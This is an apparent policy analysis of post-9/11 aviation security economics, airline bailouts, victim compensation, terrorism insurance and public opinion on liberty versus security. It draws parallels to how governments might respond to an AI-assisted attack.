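Four quarters at that rate would total 516 deaths, which is probably where the figure of 500 comes from. The study doesn't support 500 as an annual toll, because Blalock and colleagues could not measure the effect beyond March 2003 and expected it to shrink. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, still counted these deaths for a decade, at a cost of $32 billion.

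Even 129 is probably too high for that quarter, because the calculation applies the full 6.3 percent to the whole country for three months, although the study treats 33 of the 50 busiest airports as having no baggage screening until January 1.

The figure of 15 deaths per million boardings also looks high. It comes from the months after the attacks, when fear and stress were affecting travel too. A typical boarding in the data covered about 600 miles. American roads then had about 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so if a million people each drove 600 miles alone, about nine would die. But some would share cars and others would stay home. If half of the lost boardings became solo drives, 4.5 people would die per million lost boardings, or 39 per quarter once every airport was screening bags. That is about 155 a year if the effect lasted, and fewer if most of the lost trips were short.

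Other estimates are similar. The Mercatus Center cites an estimate that ten extra minutes of waiting and a $2.50 security fee cause 66 deaths a year, and an older one that a 30-minute delay causes 30 to 140. Inconvenient screening probably caused some deaths, perhaps dozens a year, but nobody has shown that it caused 500 a year.

The multiplier is still in use. During a partial shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security in early 2026, unpaid screeners stayed home and lines grew. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *From airport security lines to the Danger Zone* found about a million fewer passengers in March than the airline industry had forecast, and inferred 15 deaths from the shortfall. The institute, which wants to privatize airport security, presented this as an indication of scale. The estimate assumes that the forecast was right and that the lines caused the whole shortfall.

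### Covert tests and behavior detection

The TSA has struggled to show that its screeners find weapons. In January 2005, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that TSA screeners did no better in undercover tests than screeners had before the attacks. Ten years later, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In 2017, screeners reportedly still failed around 80 percent of undercover tests.

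The 95 percent failure rate may overstate a real attacker's chance of getting through, because department testers know how the equipment works and can fail without going to prison. Estimates of the chance that a checkpoint would stop a real bomber vary widely. *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018) assumes 30 percent, but cites a former TSA chief risk officer who put the chance of detecting a weapon or bomb at 75 to 85 percent.

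The evidence against behavior detection is stronger. The TSA spent about $200 million a year on officers who watched passengers for signs of stress or deception. GAO reviewed research covering more than 400 studies and found that people who rely on such cues detect deception no better than chance, or only slightly better. After ten years of testing and use, the TSA could not demonstrate that the program reliably identified dangerous passengers. Stewart and Mueller found no sign that the officers had ever identified a terrorist who intended to attack a flight.

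### Mueller and Stewart's cost-benefit method

Mueller and Stewart argue that asking whether a security measure makes people safer is the wrong question, since nearly any measure does so a little. They ask whether the reduction in risk is worth the money:

benefit = chance of an attack × losses from a successful attack × reduction in risk

In a 2018 study, Stewart and Mueller consider a terrorist organization that tries to destroy an airliner with a bomb carried by a passenger. To succeed, the bomber must get past every obstacle, including the police, the checkpoint and other passengers. The bomb must also work, and the explosion must bring down the plane. Stewart and Mueller estimate the chance of failure at each stage and multiply the chances of getting through, which gives the bomber a 6.9 percent chance of success.

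For the checkpoint, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Without the checkpoint and the officers who check documents, the bomber's chance of success rises from 6.9 to 10.4 percent. The reduction in risk is therefore 3.5 percentage points.
2. There is a 15 percent chance each year that someone attempts such an attack despite the security, and a successful attack costs $25 billion.
3. The annual benefit is 0.15 × 0.035 × $25 billion, or about $131 million.
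4. Checkpoints cost $3.5 billion a year. Stewart and Mueller assign half of this to bombings and the rest to hijackings, then set aside half of the bombing share as the cost of deterrence. That leaves about $900 million.
5. The ratio of benefit to cost is 131 / 900, or about 0.15.

The checkpoint therefore returns about 15 cents in prevented bombings for each dollar spent. Stewart and Mueller would accept as little as 33 cents, to allow for uncertainty and some aversion to risk. The table gives their results for several measures.

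| Measure | Benefit per dollar spent against bombings |
| --- | --- |
| Resistance by passengers and crew | $140 |
| FBI and police counterterrorism work | $0.69 |
| Bomb-sniffing dogs | $0.44 |
| No Fly List and passenger prescreening | $0.31 |
| Checkpoints and document checks | $0.15 |
| Behavior detection officers | $0.05 |
| Air marshals | $0.02 |

Stating these ratios to the cent implies too much precision. Stewart and Mueller had little data on how often each measure works, so they turned verbal judgments into numbers, with "probably not" becoming 25 percent. They show that varying these guesses changes the bomber's overall chance of success only a little. But the ratio for a single measure depends directly on the guesses, and it doubles if the assumed losses from an attack double. Air marshals and behavior detection score so badly that they would fail a cost-benefit test under almost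 any reasonable assumptions. The checkpoint's result is more open to dispute, mainly because of how the method handles deterrence.

### Cockpit doors and alert passengers

Reinforced cockpit doors, the standard example of hardening, were fairly cheap. The FAA required them on more than 6,000 planes, at $30,000 to $50,000 each. Stewart and Mueller's earlier study, *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, compared the doors with air marshals by cost per life saved.

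They assumed that without the new security, an attack like September 11 would happen once a decade, killing an average of 300 people a year. They credited measures before boarding with preventing half of these deaths and divided the other half equally among cockpit doors, passengers and crew, and air marshals, or 50 lives a year each. Because marshals were on at most about a tenth of flights, they reduced the marshals' share to five lives a year.

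- **Cockpit doors:** $40 million a year / 50 lives = $800,000 per life saved.
- **Air marshals:** $900 million a year / 5 lives = $180 million per life saved.

US regulators typically accept costs of up to $1 million to $10 million per life saved. The equal division is arbitrary, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. The doors would meet the $10 million limit if they reduced the risk by 1.33 percent. Marshals would exceed it even if they stopped every hijacking on the flights they took and no other security measure worked. Counting only lives understates the benefits, since the September 11 attacks may have cost as much as $200 billion. But even if the estimate included losses on that scale once a decade, the marshals would not be worth $900 million a year.

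Passengers' behavior changed even faster than cockpit doors did. The airline pilot Patrick Smith, whom Stewart and Mueller quote, argued that the hijackers had exploited "a weakness in our mindset" more than a weakness in screening. People on United Airlines Flight 93, the fourth plane hijacked, learned by phone what had happened to the other planes and fought back. In 2003, crew and passengers on an Australian flight overpowered a man who was trying to reach the cockpit with two sharpened wooden stakes, which a metal detector would not find. Passengers and crew also subdued a man who tried to set off a bomb in his shoes in 2001 and another who tried to set one off in his underwear in 2009.

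Secure cockpit doors and resistance to hijackers reinforce each other. A locked door is little use if the pilots open it to negotiate, and passengers have more time to act if the attacker can't reach the controls. Nobody has measured how much each contributed to preventing attacks, and the doors don't stop bombs. They also protect an attacker who is already in the cockpit. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and deliberately crashed the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

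### Deterrence

Defenders of screening reply that its main benefit is deterrence, which can't be observed directly. A terrorist who expects to be searched may never go to the airport, so a checkpoint can prevent an attack without finding anything. Since 2001, no one has hijacked a US airliner and flown it into a target, or tried to blow up a flight departing from a US airport.

The record of attacks is weak evidence that screening prevented any, because it would look much the same if very few people had wanted to attack. The decade before September 2001 also had few attacks, despite poor checkpoints. Anyone judging whether identity checks on AI users prevent attacks would face the same problem.

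The attackers' choice of weapons is some evidence of deterrence. The shoe bomber, the underwear bomber and a London group that planned to use liquid explosives in 2006 all chose bombs that were easier to hide from a search. Such bombs can be harder to set off, and the two that reached a plane failed. Checkpoints may deserve part of the credit for those failures, although they detected neither bomb. Stewart and Mueller's model leaves out this possible benefit because it treats a faulty bomb as an obstacle unrelated to screening.

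The model's attack rate, about one every six or seven years, also comes from a period when checkpoints were operating, and it would surely be higher without them. The model assigns half of the cost to deterrence and leaves that half out of the calculation, so it does not show whether that money is well spent.

By a simpler calculation, checkpoints that cost $3.5 billion a year would pay for themselves if they prevented one $25 billion attack every seven years, whether by catching the attacker or by scaring them off. That does not seem impossible. If we add Mueller and Stewart's estimate of $10 billion a year for passengers' lost time, the checkpoints would have to prevent one about every two years, which is much harder to believe.

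Even that standard may be too easy to meet, because a deterred terrorist might attack something else. Mueller counted 124 cases of planned Islamist terrorism in the United States after September 11, and none targeted an airliner in the country. Screening may have pushed some plotters toward easier targets, in which case it protected passengers more than the public as a whole.

Israel is the usual example of what stricter screening can achieve. Its airline, El Al, is an obvious target but has gone decades without a successful attack. Officials interview every passenger, and in 1986 they found a bomb that a pregnant woman was unknowingly carrying for her fiancé. When John Pistole headed the TSA, he estimated that Israel spent about ten times as much per passenger as the United States. Stewart and Mueller calculate that similar methods would roughly halve a bomber's already small chance of success,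 but would raise US aviation security spending from $10 billion to about $100 billion a year.

The US government has rarely published such calculations itself. When the TSA began installing full-body scanners in 2010, at an expected cost of $1.2 billion a year, GAO said a cost-benefit analysis was important, but Mueller and Stewart found no sign that anyone had done one. That year, after reviewing the Department of Homeland Security's methods for nearly two years, a National Research Council committee advised having "only low confidence" in most of the department's risk analyses. The exception was its analysis of natural disasters, for which the department had plenty of data.

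## Who paid for the losses after September 11?

Insurers and taxpayers paid most of the compensation for losses from the attacks. In the RAND Corporation's *Compensation for Losses from the 9/11 Attacks* (2004), Dixon and Stern counted $38.1 billion in payments. Insurers paid 51 percent of that total, governments 42 percent and charities 7 percent.

Congress passed the *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (2001) on September 21, and President Bush signed it the next day, eight weeks before he signed the law that created the TSA. The act offered airlines cash and loan guarantees, limited what victims could win from them in court, and created a public fund to compensate the victims instead.

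| Measure | Authorized | Paid or used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash grants to airlines | $5 billion | About $4.6 billion |
| Guarantees of airline loans | $10 billion | About $1.6 billion |
| Victim Compensation Fund, 2001–2004 | No limit | $7.05 billion |

### Grants and loan guarantees

The grants covered losses from the government's ground stop and other losses that the attacks caused through the end of 2001. Passenger airlines shared $4.5 billion and cargo airlines $500 million. As GAO's *Aviation Assistance* (2004) explains, each passenger airline received the smaller of two amounts:

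- its losses from the attacks;
- its share of the industry's seat capacity in August 2001 × $4.5 billion.

An airline with 10 percent of the capacity could therefore get at most $450 million, even if it had lost $600 million. To estimate losses, the Department of Transportation compared each airline's results with its forecasts from before September 11, so an airline that had expected a good autumn could show a larger loss than a similar airline that had expected a bad one. The department also subtracted any savings from cost cuts made after the attacks, and usually refused to pay for the fall in the value of an airline's planes.

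The act did not require airlines to keep their staff, and they laid off tens of thousands of people that autumn.

A new Air Transportation Stabilization Board decided which airlines would get the loan guarantees, under which the government would repay a lender if the airline didn't. Its voting members were the chair of the Federal Reserve and the secretaries of the Treasury and Transportation, or their delegates. To qualify, an airline had to show that it could not reasonably get credit elsewhere, and the board could demand a share of any later profits.

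America West was the first airline to apply. It wanted a guarantee of about $380 million on a $445 million loan. According to the Air Transportation Stabilization Board (2001), the airline offered warrants, which are rights to buy stock at a fixed price, for 5.3 percent of the company. The board held out for warrants for about a third, and even then it approved the guarantee by only 2–1, with the Treasury's representative, Peter Fisher, voting against. Aviation Strategy, a trade publication, wrote that these terms ensured that no airline would apply until it was "truly desperate". The board's executive director resigned after less than four months, saying there was little to do.

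Six airlines used loan guarantees. The largest, for $900 million, went to US Airways, which entered bankruptcy for a second time the following year. The board's *Recent Activity* page records that Frontier and Aloha repaid their loans in full and that the board turned down United in 2004. The government seems to have made an overall profit on the guarantees from fees and stock.

### The limit on lawsuits

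The act limited each airline's total liability for the attacks to the insurance it already had. Victims could sue only in a federal court in New York. Congress later extended similar protection to aircraft manufacturers, airport owners, the World Trade Center's owners and leaseholders, and some companies that had supplied screeners.

Lawsuits over the deaths and destroyed buildings could have bankrupted American and United, whose planes the hijackers had used. Under the limit, insurers would pay any damages and the airlines' shareholders would owe nothing more.

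Some families sued anyway. In 2003 Judge Alvin Hellerstein let their cases proceed, ruling that the airlines could have foreseen that hijackers might crash a plane and kill people on the ground. The last of these families settled in 2011, so no jury decided whether the airlines or their screening companies had been negligent.

### How the Victim Compensation Fund worked

The fund offered families a quicker and more certain payment than a lawsuit. In return, anyone who filed a claim gave up the right to sue for damages over the attacks. The attorney general appointed a lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg, as "special master" to run the fund. The act barred Feinberg from considering whether anyone had been negligent, and claimants could not appeal an award to a court.

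The Department of Justice's *Victim Compensation Fund Frequently Asked Questions* (2004) sets out the formula for people who died:

1. Start with the victim's after-tax pay, counting income only up to $231,000 a year, and add benefits such as health insurance.
2. Project this over the rest of an average working life, with typical raises, and deduct 3 percent for the risk of unemployment.
3. Subtract what the victim would have spent on themselves, and convert the result to its value today.
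4. Add $250,000 for the victim's suffering, plus $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependent.
5. Subtract life insurance, pensions and government death benefits, but not gifts from charities.

The fund used men's average working lives and raises for everyone, because the figures for women would have produced smaller awards.

Government Executive's *Valuing Lost Lives* (2003) gives the pay, family, deductions and final award for several victims. For two of these victims, the table calculates lost earnings backward from the final award, assuming that the fund used its standard amounts for suffering.

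| | Laborer, 47, married, three dependents | Project manager, 36, married, one dependent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual pay | $58,000 | $231,000 |
| Lost earnings and benefits | $685,250 | $3,971,171 |
| Fixed amounts | $650,000 | $450,000 |
| Insurance and other payments | −$298,694 | −$939,680 |
| Award | $1,036,556 | $3,481,491 |

The project manager earned four times as much as the laborer and was 11 years younger, so the manager's estimated lost earnings were almost six times as large. The fixed amounts and deductions reduced the difference, so the manager's award was a little over three times the laborer's.

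Awards for deaths ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million. The median was about $1.7 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Award Payment Statistics* (2005). Families of victims with very high incomes could ask for more than the formula allowed. Several sued because they thought the fund was still paying them too little, but they lost.

JURIST's *9/11 victim compensation report released; shows success, inequities* (2004) reports that families filed 2,880 of a possible 2,973 death claims, or 97 percent. The fund also paid 2,680 injured people. Its administrative costs were only 1.2 percent of the amount it awarded, though Feinberg's staff held thousands of hearings and meetings with claimants.

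The participation rate is some evidence that the fund succeeded, and Feinberg, Biros and colleagues treat it that way in *Final Report*, but families were choosing between the fund and a lawsuit that Congress had just made less valuable. Many families also resented the awards. A firefighter's widow could get less than a stockbroker's, and the fund deducted life insurance payouts, so families who had bought insurance lost some of the benefit. Feinberg came to think that equal payments might be better.

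Feinberg also advised against setting up a similar fund in advance. Congress had given nothing comparable to the victims of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing or the Oklahoma City bombing, and Feinberg thought only the national response to September 11 justified the difference. By his reasoning, victims of a later attack could expect similar compensation only if the attack caused similar grief across the country.

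The fund closed in 2004, but many rescue workers and local residents later became ill from the dust and smoke. Congress reopened it in 2011 and extended it in 2015. By 2019 it was running short of money and had begun to cut awards, so Congress agreed to pay whatever was needed and moved the deadline for claims to October 2090, as the IBM Center for The Business of Government notes. The reopened fund has awarded more than twice as much as the original.

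### When insurers withdrew

The airlines were also about to lose insurance they needed to fly. Within a week of the attacks, insurers gave seven days' notice that they were canceling airlines' war-risk cover, which pays for harm to people and property on the ground after a hijacking or act of war. They offered to restore it at higher prices, but only up to $50 million. Lenders and aircraft leasing companies required far more, so the airlines could not have flown many of their planes. Feinberg and colleagues quote Senator Patrick Leahy's warning on September 21 that without the act, all the country's airlines would probably stop flying the following Wednesday.

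The act let the government reimburse airlines for higher premiums. For further attacks in the next 180 days, the secretary of transportation could also cap an airline's liability to people on the ground at $100 million, and the government would be responsible for the rest. The FAA began selling war-risk insurance itself. Congress kept extending these arrangements, and they lasted until 2014.

Owners of offices, stadiums and other buildings faced a similar problem. Before September 2001, ordinary commercial policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. By early 2002, regulators in most states had let insurers exclude it, and lenders hesitated to finance large buildings that lacked terrorism coverage.

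Congress responded in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and promises that the government will share very large losses. Under the current terms, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its premiums from the previous year in the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest. For example, an insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in claims would pay:

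- a deductible of 0.20 × $1 billion = $200 million;
- 20 percent of the remaining $500 million = $100 million.

The government would pay the other $400 million. It must recover some of this money, and may recover the rest, through surcharges on commercial policies, so insured businesses could end up paying much of the cost.

The government shares losses only if they exceed $200 million across the industry and the Treasury certifies the attack as terrorism. The Treasury did not certify the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. Congress passed the act as a three-year measure but has renewed it four times, most recently in 2019, through the end of 2027.

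The program might do little for victims of an engineered disease. Insurers only have to offer terrorism cover on the same terms as their other cover, and many commercial policies exclude biological attacks. Workers' compensation is an important exception because states don't let insurers exclude such attacks from it.

### The SAFETY Act

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 included the SAFETY Act, which limits the liability of companies that sell antiterrorism technology. Congress worried that a company might not sell a bomb detector if lawsuits over one missed bomb could bankrupt it.

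A company can apply to the Department of Homeland Security for two levels of protection. "Designation" limits the company's liability after a terrorist attack to an amount of insurance that the department sets, and rules out punitive damages. "Certification" also gives the company a defense that can defeat a lawsuit entirely, unless the company deceived the department in its application. Both levels protect the company's customers too.

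The act's reach is still uncertain. After a gunman killed 58 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel owner MGM asked courts to rule that the act shielded it because the concert's security contractor had certification. MGM settled with the victims for up to $800 million before a court decided the question.

The act covers software and services, but only those meant to prevent terrorism or limit its harm. A system that checks AI users' identities or watches for attempts to build weapons might qualify. A general chatbot probably would not, although its developer could argue that the safeguards around it should.

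### The passenger security fee

Before 2001, airlines paid for screening. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate's aviation security bill would have charged airlines $2.50 for each boarding passenger, while the House wanted to charge passengers up to $2.50 for each one-way trip. The final law made passengers pay $2.50 each time they boarded, up to $5 for a one-way trip. Airlines also had to pay an annual charge, capped at what they had spent on screening in 2000.

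Congress later shifted more of the cost to passengers. In 2014 it ended the airlines' charge and raised the passenger fee to $5.60 per one-way trip. It also used part of the revenue to reduce the federal deficit, although the fee had never covered the full cost of the TSA. Airlines argue that they bear some of the fee, because travelers care about the total price and airlines must cut fares to keep customers.

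### Did the rescue protect careless companies?

Supporters of the rescue argued that the whole economy depended on air travel and that the airlines could not borrow. In *Statement on Signing the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act*, Bush (2001) said that the terrorists "will not shut down our vital businesses". The government had also grounded the airlines, which was a good reason to compensate them for the days they could not fly.

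The argument is weaker for the losses that followed. *Bailing Out Congress* (Lewinsohn 2005) notes that even before the attacks, airlines expected to lose $2 billion to $3 billion because of cheaper rivals, fewer business travelers and expensive labor contracts. GAO warned Congress at the time that aid could not fix such problems. According to Aviation Strategy, most large airlines could still raise money in ordinary ways by early 2002. Airlines can also keep flying in bankruptcy, as United, Delta and Northwest later did. But nobody could be sure of any of this on September 21, when insurance was about to run out.

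Critics also object that the rescue protected airlines from the cost of weak security. Airlines had hired the cheapest screeners and fought stricter rules for years. They kept the money they saved, and taxpayers and insurers paid for most of the damage.

The complaint about who paid is fair, but it is less clear that the airlines' negligence caused the attacks, since the rules had allowed short knives and crews had followed the accepted advice. A trial might have established how much the airlines were at fault, but the fund and the settlements meant that no trial took place.

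The rescue could still have made airlines less careful, because a company that expects the government to save it has less reason to prepare for trouble. The effect on security was probably small, since the TSA took over screening, but the effect on how airlines managed their finances may have been larger. After the pandemic cut air travel, Congress passed three laws in 2020 and 2021 that provided $63 billion to keep paying airline workers, and the government again took warrants. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Treasury's Assistance to the Airline Industry and National Security Businesses* (2026) says this aid might have led airlines to expect help in future crises.

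### Would AI companies get the same treatment?

AI companies would have the strongest case for federal cash if the government ordered them to take their models offline after an attack, as it grounded the airlines. The case would be weaker if customers left by choice. Companies that were unpopular before the attack could still be rescued. As late as August 2001, Congress was more interested in how airlines treated passengers than in their finances, yet it bailed them out after the attacks.

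The current trend is against shielding AI developers from liability. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following an earlier suit by Florida. According to Tech Policy Press's "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" (October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot sometimes assisted violence or failed to discourage it. OpenAI points to its protections for young users and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. If courts accept that a developer is responsible when its chatbot helps someone commit violence, the families of people killed in an AI-assisted attack could use the same argument.

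Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) reports that a discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That rule fits loss of control better than misuse, because a model that helps a terrorist may be doing what its user intended. The draft would not override stronger state laws, whereas the 2001 act replaced state lawsuits over the hijackings with a single federal cause of action.

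Senators have already proposed both limiting and expanding AI developers' liability. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to shield developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their products if they disclosed enough about how the systems worked. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced one that would make developers easier to sue. Either bill could be a starting point for legislation after a terrorist attack, though neither was written for that purpose.

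Congress limited the airlines' liability to the insurance they already had. AI developers may have little cover for an attack, because new standard wording introduced in January 2026 lets US insurers exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. If so, the same limit would leave victims with almost nothing unless Congress also created a fund for them. With a fund, taxpayers would pay for most of the harm, as they did for the families who joined the 2001 fund.

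Congress limited the airlines' liability eleven days after the attacks, before anyone had investigated the airlines' role. If it took months to establish that an AI model had helped an attacker, families could sue the model's developer before Congress acted, and their lawyers could obtain the developer's internal safety records. Congress would then have to decide whether to protect a company whose mistakes might already be public.

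## How long did Americans stay willing to trade liberty for security?

Congress passed the airline rescue, the USA PATRIOT Act and the aviation security law within ten weeks of the attacks, when Americans were unusually willing to give up liberties. By one indicator, that willingness fell by almost a third between January and September 2002. Support for particular security measures fell much less, and fear of terrorism hardly declined after 2001.

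### The main polls

Pew Research Center's *Ten Years after 9/11* (2011) has the longest polling series. Interviewers asked whether, to curb terrorism, "it will be necessary for the average person to give up some civil liberties".

*One Year Later, Concern for Civil Liberty Rising* (Carlson, 2002) describes a Gallup question that asked Americans whether the government should take all necessary steps against terrorism, "even if it meant that basic civil liberties would be violated", or stop short of violating them.

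The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked whether it is sometimes or never necessary to sacrifice some rights and freedoms to fight terrorism. The results appear in *Civil Liberties and Security* (Himberger, Gaylin and colleagues, 2011), *Civil liberties and security* (AP-NORC, 2021) and *The public is divided on whether sacrificing some rights is needed* (AP-NORC, 2023). The table gives the percentage who chose security in each series.

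| Date | Pew: giving up liberties will be necessary | Gallup: take all steps, even violations | AP-NORC: sacrifice is sometimes necessary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2001 | 55 | – | – |
| January 2002 | 55 | 47 | – |
| June 2002 | 49 | 40 | – |
| September 2002 | – | 33 | – |
| January 2007 | 40 | – | – |
| April 2009 | 27 | – | – |
| Summer 2011 | 40 | about 25 | 64 |
| 2015 | – | 30 | just over 50 |
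| 2021 | – | – | 54 |
| 2023 | – | – | about 50 |

In April 1995, the month of the Oklahoma City bombing, 49 percent of respondents to a Los Angeles Times poll said giving up liberties would be necessary. By March 1996, the share had fallen to 30 percent. After September 11, the share took more than seven years to fall that far.

The share of Americans who saw a need to sacrifice liberties for safety fell to 27 percent in 2009 but was back at 40 percent in 2011, a difference too large to be sampling error alone. Nobody has a good explanation for the rise. *Eight Years After 9/11, Fewer See Need to Sacrifice Liberties for Safety* (Heimlich, 2009) notes that the earlier fall was sharpest among Republicans, from 51 percent in 2007 to 34 percent. Some Republicans may have stopped trusting the president with extra powers when Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush, but Obama was still president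 in 2011.

### Why polls from the same year disagree

In the summer of 2011, the share of Americans who would trade liberty for security ranged from 25 to 64 percent, depending on the question. In Gallup's poll, 25 percent supported action against terrorism even if it violated basic liberties, when the other answer was to act without violating them. In Pew's, 40 percent thought people would have to give up some liberties, but this was a prediction, and a person can expect to lose liberties and still resent it. In AP-NORC's, 64 percent said some sacrifice was sometimes justified, an answer that required them to think of only one such case.

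Whether a poll asks if giving up liberties is "necessary" or if people are "willing" to do it probably affects the answers less than the size of the sacrifice does. When the Los Angeles Times asked both questions in April 1995, 53 percent of people with an opinion thought giving up some liberties would be necessary, and 57 percent were willing to do it themselves.

In the 2011 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of respondents accepted that some sacrifice of rights and freedoms is sometimes necessary, but 54 percent in the same poll said they would put rights and freedoms first if they had to choose (710 KEEL, 2011). A person can hold both views, but a politician could cite whichever number was more useful.

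### Support for particular measures

Questions about named measures tell a different story from questions about liberty in general. Pew Research Center found these percentages in favor:

| Measure | September 2001 | August 2002 | December 2006 | August 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A national identity card that everyone must carry | 70 | 59 | 57 | 57 |
| Extra airport checks on people who look Middle Eastern | – | 59 | 57 | 53 |
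| Government monitoring of credit card purchases | – | 43 | 42 | 42 |
| Government monitoring of personal calls and emails | – | 33 | 34 | 29 |

Support for the identity card fell by 11 points in the first year and then barely changed. None of the other measures lost more than six points of support in nine years. Much of the public had apparently decided by the first anniversary of the attacks which measures it would accept.

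In 2011, according to Himberger and colleagues, 65 percent of parents with children under 18 and 55 percent of other adults favored random searches of people boarding aircraft, including full-body scans or pat-downs. People who flew at least three times a year answered the survey much as everyone else did, although they underwent most of the searches.

The renewed concern for civil liberties was also not a demand for repeal. In September 2002, 62 percent of Americans told Gallup that the government should stop short of violating civil liberties, but only 15 percent thought that the Bush administration had gone too far in restricting them, and 26 percent thought it had not gone far enough. Gallup's *Americans Still Say Liberties Should Trump Anti-Terrorism*, based on a poll from June 2015, suggests one reason. By 55 to 41 percent, Americans did not think that the government's antiterrorism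 programs violated their own civil liberties. Someone who doesn't count an airport search as a loss of liberty can support both civil liberties and the search.

### Threat and trust

Darren Davis and Brian Silver, political scientists at Michigan State University, ran the most detailed early survey of who would trade liberty for security. Interviewers telephoned 1,448 adults between November 15, 2001 and January 14, 2002 (Davis and Silver 2004, *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election*). Davis and Silver oversampled African Americans and Latinos, then weighted the answers to represent the country.

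Most of the questions set a security measure against its cost to liberty. Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) gives the results:

- 82 percent opposed racial profiling;
- 77 percent opposed searching suspected terrorists without a warrant;
- 66 percent opposed monitoring phone calls and emails;
- 54 percent supported a national identity card;
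- 71 percent would make it a crime to belong to a terrorist organization.

Differences in wording may explain why the result on profiling seems to conflict with a Pew survey a few months later, in which 59 percent favored extra airport checks on people of Middle Eastern appearance. Davis and Silver told their respondents that profiling harasses innocent people, while Pew asked only about "extra checks" at airports.

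Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, found that people who felt more threatened were less supportive of civil liberties. Fear for the country, measured by concern that the United States would suffer another attack within three months, predicted this much better than fear for oneself. Liberals supported civil liberties more than conservatives did, but moved toward the conservative position when they felt highly threatened. African Americans were much less willing to trade civil liberties for security than whites or Latinos.

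Trust in government mattered too, because people who distrusted it were reluctant to give it more power even if frightened. Those who felt no threat and never trusted the government took the civil liberties side about 70 percent of the time, compared with just under 50 percent for those who were very worried and always trusted it. Davis and Silver concluded that trust also changes the effect of threat, but this is less certain. In Davis's later analysis of the same survey, threat and trust each had a clear effect, but their interaction was not statistically significant.

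The survey also tested how firmly people held their views. Interviewers asked supporters of indefinite detention for foreign terrorism suspects to suppose that innocent people could be locked up for a very long time, and 42 percent moved toward civil liberties. They asked opponents to suppose that detention would prevent other crimes, and 43 percent moved the other way. Because a single argument shifted about four in ten people on each side, a poll taken before the public has heard the arguments is a poor guide to how a debate will end.

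Davis and Silver interviewed many of the same people again in 2003 and 2004. According to an Independent Institute review of Davis's book on the surveys, willingness to give up rights had declined significantly by November 2004. But the share who took the civil liberties side on most questions rose only from 61 to 65 percent.

### Fear that did not fade

In *Public Opinion and Counterterrorism Policy* (2018), Mueller and Stewart collected poll questions about terrorism and found that fear had barely declined since the end of 2001. Just after the attacks, 58 percent of Americans worried that they or a relative would become a victim. That fell to around 40 percent by the end of the year and stayed there for a decade and a half. In late 2013, more than 70 percent still thought an attack with many deaths was likely in the near future.

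There were good reasons to expect less fear of terrorism. Mueller and Stewart calculated that an American's annual chance of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States after 2001 was about one in 50 million, compared with one in 8,200 for a car crash. The government had also spent more than $1 trillion extra on domestic security, but the spending did not make Americans feel safer.

Falling trust in government is one possible explanation for why people became less willing to give up liberties while staying about as afraid. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who trusted the government most or all of the time rose from 30 percent in early 2001 to 65 percent after the attacks, then fell to 49 percent by December. In Davis and Silver's repeat interviews, concern about another attack stayed at 80 percent or more, but it became a weaker predictor of people's views on civil liberties.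 Changes in trust explained shifts in those views better than changes in perceived threat did.

Terrorism also stopped being what people thought about most. Mueller and Stewart note that the share of Americans calling it the country's most important problem never exceeded 20 percent after 2002. Many people who told pollsters they were worried about terrorism were probably not thinking about it the rest of the time.

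Mueller and Stewart think fear lasted after 9/11 because Islamist terrorism seemed to be part of a large, hidden foreign conspiracy. They compare it to the fear of American communists. About 40 percent of the public considered communists a great danger in 1954, and 30 percent still did in the mid-1970s, when the press had stopped writing about them. Fear after the Oklahoma City bombing, which an American carried out, faded within a few years. Two cases of terrorism are weak evidence for this theory, but if it is right, an AI-assisted attack by a foreign group would frighten people for much longer than an equally deadly one by an American acting alone.

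### Did opinion drive policy?

Mueller and Stewart argue that the public drove counterterrorism policy and that politicians mostly responded. They cite Obama, who said in early 2015 that the Islamic State was not an existential threat to the United States. A year later, 77 percent of people following news about the group thought that it was. This shows that a president can fail to calm the public, but it is weak evidence about the speech's effect, because the group's supporters had killed 130 people in Paris in the meantime. The speech might have worked better in a year without such an attack.

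The public wanted action in 2001 but had much less influence over which action the government took. The identity card was the most popular measure on Pew's list, with 70 percent support, but Congress refused to authorize one. The PATRIOT Act expanded surveillance of communications, although only a third of Americans favored monitoring personal calls and emails when Pew asked in 2002. Agency backing, which the surveillance powers had and the card lacked, seems to have mattered more than popularity.

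Public opinion also doesn't explain well when policy was relaxed. Gallup suggests that renewed concern for liberty may help explain why Congress cut back some surveillance powers in 2015, but most of that change in opinion had happened by September 2002, almost 13 years earlier.

In AP-NORC's surveys, the share of Republicans who thought it sometimes necessary to give up rights fell from 69 percent in 2011 to 62 percent in 2015 and 46 percent in 2021, while the share of Democrats stayed close to 64 percent. Opposition to Democratic presidents may explain part of the Republican decline, but it can't explain all of it, because Democrats held the White House in all three years.

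### What Americans already want for AI

Most Americans supported regulating AI before any mass-casualty attack. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 58 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent that it would go too far. In a Gallup survey that year, 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development.

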